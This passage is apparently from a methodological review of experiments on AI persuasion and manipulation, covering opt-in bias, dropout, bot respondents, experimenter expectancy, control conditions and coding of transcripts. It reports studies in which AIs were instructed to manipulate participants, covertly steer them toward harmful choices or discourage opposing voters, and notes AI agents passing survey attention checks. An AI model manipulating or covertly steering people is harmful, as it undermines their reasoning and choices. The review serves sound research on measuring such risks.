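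*0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points*

The study's figure is more than twice the true one for the population.

More generally, if *w* is the willing share of the population, the study overstates the population effect by

*(1 − w) × (effect on willing people − effect on unwilling people)*

which here is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points. A low acceptance rate does no harm by itself. If unwilling people would also have shifted by 10 points, the study would be right about everyone even though 70% of them refused. But researchers can't observe the effect on people who refuse, so they can't calculate the bias from their own data.

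### Are willing people easier to persuade?

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion in real elections. The article drew this same objection. In August and September 2024, they recruited 2,306 Americans through Prolific and another online service, CloudConnect. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 and named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random, and rated their preference again. Everyone talked to a persuasive AI, so the main comparison was between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups.

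The conversations moved preferences by about 3 points towards the AI's candidate, and about a third of that shift remained about six weeks later. The effects were two to three times as large in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. There, the AI moved voting intentions by about 10 percentage points among people who had not initially supported its candidate. In Massachusetts, 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and support moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on their initial views.

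*Nature* published the peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025) along with the replies. One reviewer pointed out that participants knew they would be talking to an AI, and argued that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments. People on a survey website also expect to complete a task, whereas voters may be distracted, cynical or reluctant.

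Rand and the other researchers accepted this. They added a passage to the article saying that people who join survey panels and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects than people who don't. They also wrote that campaigns would struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot, particularly their opponents' supporters, whose views had shifted the most.

Who takes part in a study can depend on what people think they are agreeing to. Nature Asia (2025) reported in its summary of the research that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the methods text quoted in the replies, however, the researchers told participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. The methods text is better evidence of what participants read. It suggests that the study selected people who were willing to talk to an AI, which is a weaker filter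 than willingness to let one try to persuade them.

#### What the participants' differences reveal

Researchers can look for hints of opt-in bias by comparing participants with each other. If people who trust AI respond more strongly, a sample with too many of them will overstate the effect. Rand reports that people who trusted AI more were persuaded more in all the experiments. People who were heavily involved in politics were persuaded less, and there was some evidence that older people were too. The effects were still significant among people with low trust in AI or high political involvement.

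Two reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, suspected that people who already used chatbots might account for part of the effect. The researchers had not asked about chatbot use in the US, so they added a question in Canada and Poland. Regular users' views shifted somewhat more in Canada, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .08), and Poland showed little sign of a difference (*p* = .65). The researchers concluded that chatbot habits were not a key influence. This seems fair for Poland, but the Canadian result is too uncertain to rule out an influence there.

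Average trust in AI in the American sample was 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 28, so the sample included many sceptics. Researchers can also correct for traits they measure. If a sample has too many people who trust AI, they can give those people's answers less weight so that the sample matches the population.

Weighting sceptical participants more heavily makes up for the sceptics who refused to take part only if the two groups are alike. That is doubtful, because someone who distrusts AI but will chat with one for a few dollars has shown more openness than someone who closes the advert.

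#### How to reach less willing people

Researchers could learn more by making the study attractive to people who would normally refuse. They could offer a randomly chosen half of the people they invite a higher fee, then compare the AI's effect at the two fees. Suppose 30% accept the normal fee and shift by an average of 10 points, while 50% accept the higher fee and shift by an average of 7.6. If the fee itself doesn't change how people respond, the extra 20% must have shifted by

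*(0.5 × 7.6 − 0.3 × 10) ÷ 0.2 = 4 points*

This would be direct evidence that less willing people are harder to persuade. It would not cover the half who refused both offers, and a generous fee might make people more eager to please the researchers. A cheaper version would vary whether the advert mentions AI. When it doesn't, some people would leave after learning about the AI from the consent form, but those who stayed would not have signed up out of curiosity about AI.

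### When dropout undoes random assignment

The fourth filter is different because people can leave after random assignment, and the AI can be their reason for leaving. Suppose a persuasive AI moves half of a group of 100 people by 10 points towards its position and irritates the other half so much that they move 10 points away. Its true average effect is zero. If 20 of the irritated people close the window before the final questions, the remaining 80 have an average shift of

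*(50 × 10 − 30 × 10) ÷ 80 = 2.5 points*

If opinions in the control group didn't change, its average change would be zero, and the study would report that the AI persuades people when on average it doesn't. Adjusting for people's first answers would not fix this if those who left had started with the same opinions as those who stayed. The bias would also remain if 20 people left the control group out of boredom, because the dropout rates would be equal but different kinds of people would have left each group.

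In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, 2,457 people answered all the questions that came before the conversation and 2,306 finished the study, a loss of about 6%. Another reviewer worried that the people who stayed might be more amenable to LLMs, and asked when the others had left. The researchers couldn't say, because their software only saved complete conversations.

Rand reports no significant difference in dropout between people assigned to the pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs, and the confidence interval makes a gap of more than about three percentage points unlikely. The people who finished were also similar across the two groups on more than 20 characteristics measured beforehand.

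Dropout is very unlikely to have produced the result, because only 6% of participants left. They would have needed to move about 46 points away from the AI's candidate to cancel the 3-point shift among everyone else. If they had not moved at all, the average shift would fall from 3 points to 2.8.

More people dropped out at the follow-up, which 1,936 people (84%) completed. Dropout again did not differ significantly between the groups. If the effect had disappeared completely in everyone who didn't return, about 29% of it would have remained after six weeks, instead of 34%.

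The equal dropout in these figures keeps the comparison between the two groups fair, but it doesn't rule out opt-in bias, because the count of 2,457 excludes anyone who refused at the advert or the consent form. Equal dropout would be expected from this design, since both groups talked to an AI and someone who hated chatbots had the same reason to leave either. Dropout is more likely to bias a study that compares an AI conversation with a page of text, because only one group has to use the chatbot.

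Researchers can also cause the same problem by removing people after assignment, as Ballot and colleagues did with participants who doubted that their partner was human. The safest course is to screen people before assignment, analyse everyone assigned whose answers are available, and report how many people each group lost at each stage.

### Small studies with narrow entry rules

Strict screening can limit a study's findings to a particular kind of person. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recruited people through Prolific and posters on the Chinese social media service WeChat. Participants had to have used LLMs or personal assistants, and could not have a physical or mental illness. They discussed either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, with a neutral AI or one of two AIs that were secretly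 steering them towards a harmful option.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative AI, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative AIs. It was much lower with the neutral AI, though the article gives the figure as 36% in the abstract and 28% in the results.

The researchers analysed data from 233 of the 326 people who registered, or 71%. They report that 72 left after the first questionnaire, 12 failed an attention check and 19 broke the study's rules. These 103 losses would leave 223 people, ten fewer than the researchers analysed. The gap between the AIs is too large for ten people to explain, but an accurate count for each group would show whether the losses were balanced.

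Sabour and colleagues had good reason to adopt the health rule, which protected people from distress, but it probably also made the AI look less dangerous than it would be to the public. Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices. If people with mental illnesses tend to have lower self-esteem, the study excluded some of those most at risk, including many who might ask a chatbot for emotional advice.

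Requiring experience with AI may have pushed the result the other way. Participants with more trust in AI made somewhat more harmful financial choices, although this was not statistically significant (*p* = .09). There is no good way to tell which rule mattered more, because the study's groups were too small to estimate effects for particular kinds of people. It divided 233 participants among three AIs and two kinds of decision, with about 39 people in each combination.

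For *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues recruited an even more specialised group of 120 people from academic mailing lists and professional online communities. All of them had used chatbots, their average age was 28.6, and about a third had a background in computer science. Each person completed 12 tasks, some with manipulative responses from an LLM and some with neutral ones. Participants averaged 0.58 on a 0-to-1 index of compliance, trust and emotional reaction when the LLM appealed to authority, and 0.22 when it was neutral.

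Because the same people saw both kinds of response, differences between people can't explain the gap. This design controls for those differences even better than random assignment to separate groups, but young, educated chatbot users still don't resemble the public. If older people are harder to persuade, as some evidence from Lin and colleagues suggests, the effect could be smaller in a wider population. The computer scientists in the sample might also know more than most people about how LLMs fail, which would tend to make the effect larger in a wider population.

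Asif and colleagues also measured lasting effects after a day and after a week, but give no dropout figures. Some participants in an online study normally fail to return. If those who felt manipulated were less likely to come back, the effects of the manipulation would look more durable than they were.

A small sample and a narrow sample are separate problems. Testing 12,000 people from the same mailing lists would give a very precise estimate, but only for people on those lists. A random sample of 120 adults would give an imprecise estimate for the whole adult population, though it would be right on average if everyone invited took part.

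### Do results carry over to other countries?

Where researchers recruit also determines who sees the advert. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements after talking to an AI or reading cards that favoured one side. In each domain, the researchers recorded whether people strengthened their belief, switched sides, agreed to an action such as signing a petition, or committed money.

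Across these 12 outcomes, 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US showed a significant difference, while fewer than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US did. Indian participants were more likely to commit to actions and to give up money in the policy and health studies, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that findings from one place don't necessarily apply in another, but the 22 differences don't show that the AI had more influence in one country than another. For these tests, the researchers combined everyone in each country, apparently including people who read the cards and never talked to an AI. Suppose 45% of Indian participants sign a petition after talking to the AI and 40% after reading the cards, while in the UK the figures are 25% and 20%. Indian participants would be far more likely to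 sign, but the AI would have added 5 percentage points in both countries.

The materials differed as well. Indian participants considered Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies, and chose between Indian investment funds. Their bonus was 180 rupees, while British participants received £3 and Americans $3. Researchers have to adapt a study to make sense locally, but a difference in results between countries could then come from the people, the policies or the money. People who do paid online tasks may also differ more from the general public in one country than in another.

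The smaller effect that Lin and colleagues found in the US is hard to interpret for the same reason. Americans may be harder to persuade, but they had also already heard a great deal about Trump. Rand suggests this familiarity as an explanation, along with the difference between two-party and multi-party elections. The AI in the US experiment was also told to discourage opposing voters from voting while trying to win them over, which may have muddled its message. To compare national audiences, researchers would need to use issues that are equally unfamiliar in each country and measure the AI's effect against a control group in each.

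### Participants who know the routine

Online panels let people take part in one study after another, as many did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later used the same website, policies and persuasion prompt, so some of their participants may have recognised the whole procedure.

Someone who recognises a persuasion test may look for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, or may have learned that agreeing is the quickest way to finish. In a deception test, people who have read debriefings from earlier studies may start out more suspicious.

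Even when random assignment spreads these people evenly between groups, they affect the average. If they made up 45% of the sample, as in Hackenburg's experiments, and shifted by 2 points less than newcomers, a measured effect of 9.4 points would mean that newcomers shifted by about 10.3. Researchers can easily check for this by recording how many similar studies each person has done and comparing newcomers with the rest. The comparison would be imperfect because people who keep coming back may have been different from the start.

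### Participants who are not people

Automated respondents are a more serious problem, because their answers aren't evidence about human persuasion. A participant can have an LLM write the chat messages, or have an AI agent complete the whole paid study. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. An LLM can also pass the check Hackenburg and colleagues used, which asked people to write a few coherent sentences before they started.

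It is much harder to know how many such respondents there are, since the successful ones look like people. Their effect on a persuasion study depends on how they answer. Suppose the AI shifts real people by 10 points and a tenth of the sample is automated. If the automated respondents never change their answers, the measured effect falls to 9 points. If they agree with whatever they have just read and shift by 40 points, it rises to

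*0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 points*

Random assignment puts similar numbers of these participants in each group, but it doesn't cancel their influence, because only the treatment group has a persuasive AI to respond to.

Automated participants can distort a Turing test either as interrogators or as the humans being compared with the AI. If an interrogator hands the conversation to an LLM, the verdict is the LLM's rather than a person's. If one of the supposed humans uses an LLM to write replies, the interrogator has to choose between two machines, and the AI on test will look more human than it is. The test could then seem to show that people can't tell an AI from a human, even though the interrogator never read a human's replies.

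Researchers can make cheating harder. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window to keep them from looking up invented charities, and this also makes it harder to copy text into a chatbot. It would not stop someone with a second device or an agent that controls the browser. Testing people in a supervised room would be more reliable but far more expensive, and it would bring back the first two filters in a stronger form, because only people who live nearby and are willing to travel could take part. As a practical compromise, researchers could run a small supervised version alongside a large online study. If the AI's effect were similar in both, automated respondents would be unlikely to explain it.

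## How researchers' expectations reach the results

Researchers who expect an AI to be persuasive may unintentionally run their test in a way that makes the AI look persuasive. This is an *experimenter expectancy effect*, in which a researcher's conduct, choices or scoring push a result towards what the researcher expects. It differs from a demand effect, which depends on what participants think the study is meant to show, although they may get that idea from the researcher's manner.

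Researchers who expect a particular result may treat some participants differently from others, design conditions that favour one side, or score doubtful cases in the direction they expect. Most of the classic experiments concern contact with participants, which online tests of AI have largely removed. The design of the conditions probably matters more in those tests, because researchers still have to decide what the AI competes against.

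### Contact with participants

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got 89% of answers right when his owner knew the answer, but only 6% when his owner didn't. The questioner visibly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and Hans took this as his cue to stop.

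In the 1960s the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode produced an effect like this on purpose. They gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain. They told six students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that their rats were genetically bad at them. The students then taught the rats to run a maze, and the supposedly bright rats did better. Students who believed they had bright rats also reported handling them more, and more gently.

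The experiment used 60 rats but varied the beliefs of only 12 students. Just two or three good animal handlers happening to get "bright" rats could have made a noticeable difference. Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed Rosenthal's wider evidence in 1968 and argued that expectancy effects were harder to produce than he had suggested. Critics also pointed out that an experimenter who expects a result may misrecord the outcome without influencing the subject at all.

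In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) timed the same behaviour with both sensors and people, to distinguish experimenters' influence on participants from errors in recording. They repeated a 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, in which students who unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked down a corridor more slowly than other students. The person timing the walks in 1996 did not know who had seen the words, but the experimenter who handed out the task could have known.

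In their first experiment, Doyen and colleagues timed 120 students with infrared sensors hidden in the corridor and used sealed envelopes to keep experimenters from learning which version of the task each student had. Students who had seen words about old age walked at about the same speed as those who had not (6.27 seconds and 6.39 seconds).

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited ten experimenters to test five students each. They told half that the words would make people walk slower, and the other half that the words would make people walk faster. To strengthen these beliefs, they briefed each experimenter for an hour and had an actor pose as the first participant and behave as the experimenter expected. They also made it obvious which students had seen the words. They claimed that the sensors were unreliable and asked the experimenters to time the students with a stopwatch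 as well.

| What experimenters expected | Timed by | Saw words about old age | Saw neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s | +0.43 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s | +0.52 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s | +0.06 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s | −0.63 s |

The sensors measured only the students' walking times, while the stopwatch times also included the experimenters' timing errors. Changing what the experimenters believed changed the measured effect of the words by 0.37 seconds on the sensors (0.43 minus 0.06) and by 1.15 seconds on the stopwatches. About two-thirds of the apparent effect of belief on the stopwatch results therefore came from timing errors. If the researchers had used only stopwatches, they would have reported that words about old age can make people walk faster.

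The evidence for contact is weaker than these figures suggest. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 0.37 seconds has a margin of error of nearly half a second, so the true figure could be zero. A clearer difference is that students whose experimenter expected slow walking took about 0.7 seconds longer than the others, whether or not they had seen the words. But an influence that slows everyone equally cancels out when researchers compare students who saw the words with those who didn't.

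#### What survives when participants meet only a web page

An experimenter can influence one group more than another only if they know who is in which group and can treat the groups differently. In a typical online test, software assigns the groups and shows everyone in a group the same text, and participants never see or hear the experimenter. The researchers' expectations may still show in the wording, but the wording is a fixed part of the frame that anyone can read and criticise afterwards.

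Researchers' expectations can still reach participants when a person types to them. In *Who are you?*, the team member whom the AI imitated was also the human in the comparison. Someone who hopes the imitation will succeed might type a little less like themselves. In studies that compare AI with human persuaders, the humans also talk to participants and often know what the study is about. If they earn a bonus for changing minds, they might even ask participants to help them get it. This would make the humans look more persuasive, so it couldn't explain a result in which the AI does better.

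The AI also interacts with participants and follows instructions the researchers wrote. If those instructions mentioned a participant's group, the AI could treat each group differently, as an experimenter could. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided this in their test of disclosures by never sending group assignments to the chatbot's server.

### How the comparison affects the measured effect

Researchers measure an AI's effect against an alternative, such as a page of text or a human persuader. The weaker the alternative, the larger the AI's effect looks. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it only makes the people in each group similar.

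The study of harmful manipulation by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows how much the alternative can matter. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's own models, and defined manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. They randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- In *explicit steering*, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to support a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
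- In *non-explicit steering*, the AI had the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive participants or make up information.
- In the *control condition*, participants read one-sided cards instead of talking to the AI.

Each topic had its own cover story. Participants in the policy study believed that the researchers were working with local non-profit organisations. Those in the finance study thought they were testing an AI-driven investment platform, and those in the health study an AI-powered health platform. The last two stories may have given the AI some authority, since people testing an AI product have a reason to take its advice and see what happens. People in the control group also heard about the platform but had no AI to advise them.

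The researchers also invented the non-profits, investment funds and food supplements, so participants had no earlier opinion of them and both sides of a policy had a suitable charity. For example, people who supported replacing Indian farm subsidies with cash could give part of their bonus to the "Krishi Direct Foundation", while opponents could give to an invented farmers' group. The charity and petition always matched the opinion a participant ended up with. A donation or signature therefore showed that people would act on that opinion, but not that the AI had given it to them.

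#### Why the AI looked weak on health

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as *odds ratios*. In the policy study, 312 people in the control group strengthened their belief and 354 did not, so the odds were 312 ÷ 354 = 0.88. Among people who talked to the AI with manipulative instructions, 371 strengthened their belief and 289 did not, so the odds were 1.28. The odds ratio is 1.28 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.46. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the cards.

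By this measure, the AI was most effective on finance and least effective on health, but the ratios could be read differently given the percentages behind them. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the side the AI or cards favoured, and "switched" covers those who began on the other side.

| Outcome and subject | After the cards | After AI with manipulative instructions | After AI with only a goal | Odds ratio, manipulative AI against cards |
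|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, policy | 47% | 56% | 55% | 1.46 |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 49% | 42% | 4.76 |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 59% | 50% | 1.04 |
| Switched, policy | 31% | 49% | 46% | 2.10 |
| Switched, finance | 35% | 65% | 62% | 3.44 |
| Switched, health | 46% | 55% | 41% | 1.42 |

After talking to the manipulative AI, 59% of people strengthened their belief on health, a higher share than on either of the other subjects. Health still has the lowest odds ratio because the health cards worked almost as well as the AI. The AI had its greatest advantage over the cards on finance, partly because the finance cards persuaded so few people.

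If the health cards had been only as persuasive as the policy cards, and the AI's results had stayed the same, the odds ratios on health would have been about 1.6 for strengthening and 2.7 for switching. Both are higher than the policy figures, so health would no longer have been the subject on which the AI did worst. This is a rough estimate, because people may be more willing to change their minds about a supplement than about a tax, no matter who is trying to persuade them.

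Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the way they introduced the cards may have helped make the health cards persuasive. They presented the policy cards as summaries of top search results, the finance cards as analysts' views and the health cards as reviews from focus groups. People may find other users' experiences more convincing than search summaries. But the cards' contents also differed. One health card described falling asleep within 15 minutes, while a finance card explained that a fund held 500 companies. The study therefore can't show whether the introduction or the content made the health cards persuasive. To find out, researchers could show everyone the same cards and randomly vary their stated source.

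The AI may also have been worse at talking about health. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 or 3.3 out of 5 on health, depending on its instructions, and above 4 on the other subjects. They also found it more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues think that safety training may have kept it close to the information in its instructions. Its weaker performance could explain why significantly fewer people strengthened their belief after talking to the AI that had only a goal than after the cards. It doesn't explain as well why the manipulative AI, which people also rated poorly, changed many people's minds.

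This doesn't mean that the researchers chose the cards to get a particular result, and they themselves reported the difference between the cards. But a company testing its own model has a reason to prefer a strong alternative, while a team hoping to draw attention to a danger has a reason to prefer a weak one. Readers therefore need the percentages for each group as well as the ratio between them. An extra group that received no arguments would also show how much the cards influenced people.

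#### Did the manipulation make the difference?

The two AI conditions test manipulation better than the cards do, because participants in both had a conversation. On policy, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it had manipulative instructions, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. But the manipulative AI did significantly better on three of the 12 outcomes: strengthening beliefs on finance, and both belief measures on health.

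Most of the advantage over the cards therefore seems to come from something the two AIs shared, such as ordinary arguments or back-and-forth conversation. Akbulut and colleagues accept this, which is why they call the outcome "persuasive efficacy." If they had compared only the manipulative AI with the cards, it would have been easy to credit manipulation with the whole effect.

The effects on behaviour were smaller. In the policy study, 12% of the control group gave up part of their bonus for a charity, compared with 15% of each AI group, but the difference was not significant. In the finance study, 52% of the control group invested their extra bonus in the strategy they had chosen, compared with 62% of people who had talked to the manipulative AI and 60% of those whose AI had only a goal. Both AI groups differed significantly from the control group.

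### Which humans should an AI have to beat?

Researchers who compare AI with human persuaders have to decide which people to recruit and how to motivate them. People paid a flat fee for taking part have little reason to argue well. If they lose to an AI, the result may only show that they did not try very hard.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid persuaders for this reason. They recruited 1,242 Americans in February 2025. Some took a quiz while others tried to persuade them of a right or wrong answer. The 50 most persuasive people each earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee. The most accurate quiz takers could also win £10, so being misled could cost them money. Other quiz takers talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or took the quiz alone.

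| Answer the persuader argued for | Chose it with Claude | Chose it with a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

The bonus rules out the objection that the human persuaders had nothing to gain, but it was fairly small. With 354 persuaders and 50 prizes, the average persuader could expect to win about £1.40. On average, human persuaders wrote only 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Perhaps the humans couldn't type much more in the time, or perhaps the prize didn't motivate them. A group of persuaders with no bonus would have shown whether the money made any difference.

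A second study tested DeepSeek v3 but, for lack of time, had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues instead compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study, using only the question types that appeared in both. DeepSeek persuaded significantly more people to choose wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%), but not significantly more to choose right ones. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so differences between the groups could have contributed to either result.

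#### Champions, canvassers and £1,000 prizes

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) went much further to find and motivate strong opponents. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Three of the experiments used the standard before-and-after test, with UK policies as the topics and a non-political chat as the control.

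Each group of human persuaders deals with a different objection to the AI's success:

- Laypeople from Prolific provide a link to earlier research, which mostly used people like them.
- Ordinary people may be unskilled, so the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 laypeople and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI.
- Tournament winners may still lack training. The researchers therefore recruited 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.
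- Debaters might not know what works in an online chat. Before a second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their past conversations had changed minds, and read what the AI would have said in their place.
- Debaters compete to impress judges, not to win over strangers, so the researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

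The four best persuaders in each expert group won between £250 and £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned about £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI. With this much money on offer, the experts were very likely trying to persuade.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
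| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI beat every group, but its lead over coached debaters was half its lead over laypeople. If the researchers had tested only laypeople, they would have reported an advantage twice as large from an equally careful experiment. The exact leads depend on the analysis. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead over debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching may not have helped, because the debaters' 1.0-point improvement was not statistically significant.

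Most of these choices gave the humans a better chance, so the researchers' expectations probably don't explain the AI's victory. But the AI also had help, because its instructions used the strategy that had worked best in the earlier *Science* experiments. Those experiments had a very similar format, recruited participants from the same website, and provided tens of thousands of conversations to learn from, which no human debater had.

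The format also suited the AI. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed in one condition, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This doesn't make the original comparison unfair, because a real campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down. But the comparison shows only that the AI was better than experts at typed conversation, where it can supply far more information than a person could type. The experiments can't show who would be more persuasive on a doorstep, where canvassers normally work and can speak much faster than they type.

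#### Why real donations help

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. All of them could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

Compared with the control group, people gave 17.2 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser, a difference of 10.8 pence (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). People had to give up money to help the charity, so this result is harder to dismiss as politeness than a change in a slider rating. However, the money was only a pound, which the researchers had just given them. Some may have donated to look generous, but people who talked to a canvasser had the same reason to.

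Using a real charity also means that researchers don't have to decide how to describe an invented one. Akbulut and colleagues had to write a description for each invented non-profit, and a more appealing description could have led people to donate more often, though it wouldn't have favoured the AI over the cards unless it appealed more to one group. Save the Children already had a reputation, and the canvassers had years of practice asking people to support it.

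### Scoring

Doyen's experiment shows that expectations can affect even stopwatch timings, which seem objective. In medicine, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues have reviewed trials that each had some assessors who knew which treatment patients had received and others who did not. On average, the assessors who knew reported larger benefits. This is strong evidence because both groups assessed the same trial. Luke Holman and colleagues reported in 2015 that life science studies also tend to find larger effects when researchers record data without blinding. This evidence is weaker because researchers who skip blinding may be less careful in other ways.

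Researchers' expectations influence results most when someone has to judge the outcome. An assessor's expectations can affect a rating of a patient's depression, but not a record of whether the patient is alive. The main result of most persuasion tests is fairly safe from biased scorers, because participants mark their own answers on a slider and software records the number, so no researcher has to interpret it.

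Researchers still decide how to turn participants' numerical answers into results. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened only if the participant moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 90 needed to move 5 points, while someone who started at 60 needed to move 20. A different rule could have produced different percentages. A team that tries several rules and reports the one with the most impressive result can exaggerate an effect even if every answer is accurate.

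#### Coding transcripts for manipulation

The medical evidence is most relevant to people who read AI transcripts and decide whether the AI was manipulative. If an AI writes "You'll regret it if you wait", that could be a guilt trip, false urgency or sensible advice. A coder who knows that the AI was instructed to manipulate is like a participant in a lie-detection study who has been warned to expect lies, and may need less evidence to judge the AI manipulative.

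Suppose 10% of an AI's replies are clearly manipulative, 20% are doubtful and the rest are clearly fine, whatever its instructions were. A coder counts half of the doubtful replies as manipulative when they come from an AI with manipulative instructions, but only a tenth when they come from an ordinary AI. The coder will report

*10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%*

for the first AI and

*10% + 0.1 × 20% = 12%*

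for the second. The AIs behaved identically, and the whole difference of 8 percentage points comes from what the coder knew. With only 5% of replies in doubt, the same habit would produce a difference of just 2 points.

Doubtful cases seem to be common. Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for the eight manipulative tactics, and compared its answers with people's. It was right on 95% of clear examples labelled by university experts, but agreed with human coders only 57% of the time on a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Its accuracy on ordinary replies is probably in between, because the harder set left out the obviously harmless ones.

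The researchers also measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the LLM, and −0.05 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the LLM's concept of manipulation is more stable than laypeople's. But 0.15 is close to chance, and it comes from a few difficult replies. If experts and laypeople can't agree on what manipulation looks like, a coder's expectations could easily influence the count.

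Unlike a human coder on the research team, an LLM judge that sees only the reply isn't told which condition the reply came from, so biased scoring is less likely to have produced the large gap between 30.3% and 8.8%. But the researchers chose the eight tactics, wrote the definitions and picked the examples that the judge learned from. If those examples resemble the tactics in the manipulative AI's instructions, the judge will be good at finding manipulation in that condition and may miss other kinds elsewhere. It will also make the same mistake every time, so scoring more transcripts won't help.

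Hiding the condition may not be enough if the text reveals it. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repetitive features in the persuaders' messages, such as reused sentence patterns. It counted an average of 3.1 in the humans' messages, 5.3 in Claude's and 5.7 in DeepSeek's. They argue that these differences are too large to be explained by the judge's bias. But the judge could probably tell which messages came from an LLM, and the LLMs had written several times as much, which gave them more opportunities to repeat themselves. A count per hundred words would be a fairer comparison.

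## Hiding the purpose of a test from participants

A coder who can't tell which AI wrote a message can't favour one of them. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to participants and hide a study's purpose from them. They can disguise the hypothesis with a cover story, as the DeepMind researchers did with their invented health and investment platforms. They can tell people about the study but hide the AI's goal. They can also hide the study itself, so that people take part without having agreed to.

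The argument for concealment in persuasion tests goes roughly like this:

- People who know that someone is trying to persuade them behave differently from people who don't.
- The targets of real persuasion often don't know.
- A test that is meant to predict real persuasion must therefore hide its purpose.

### Does knowing make people resist?

Disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade sometimes weakens its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure roughly halved it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue with Americans against a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. Neither change detectably weakened the AI's effect, but telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened it substantially.

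The experiment would probably have detected a halving, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. The researchers calculated that 150 people in one version and 350 in the standard version would give them an 80% chance of detecting a halving. They ended up with 132 people who knew the AI's aim and 333 in the standard version.

The topics may explain some of the disagreement. A conspiracy theory rests on factual claims, and people who learn that a piece of evidence is wrong can't easily believe it again just because they remember that the AI was trying to persuade them. A policy question depends more on values and on which facts the speaker selects, so the speaker's motives matter more. The alarming wording of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warning may also have contributed.

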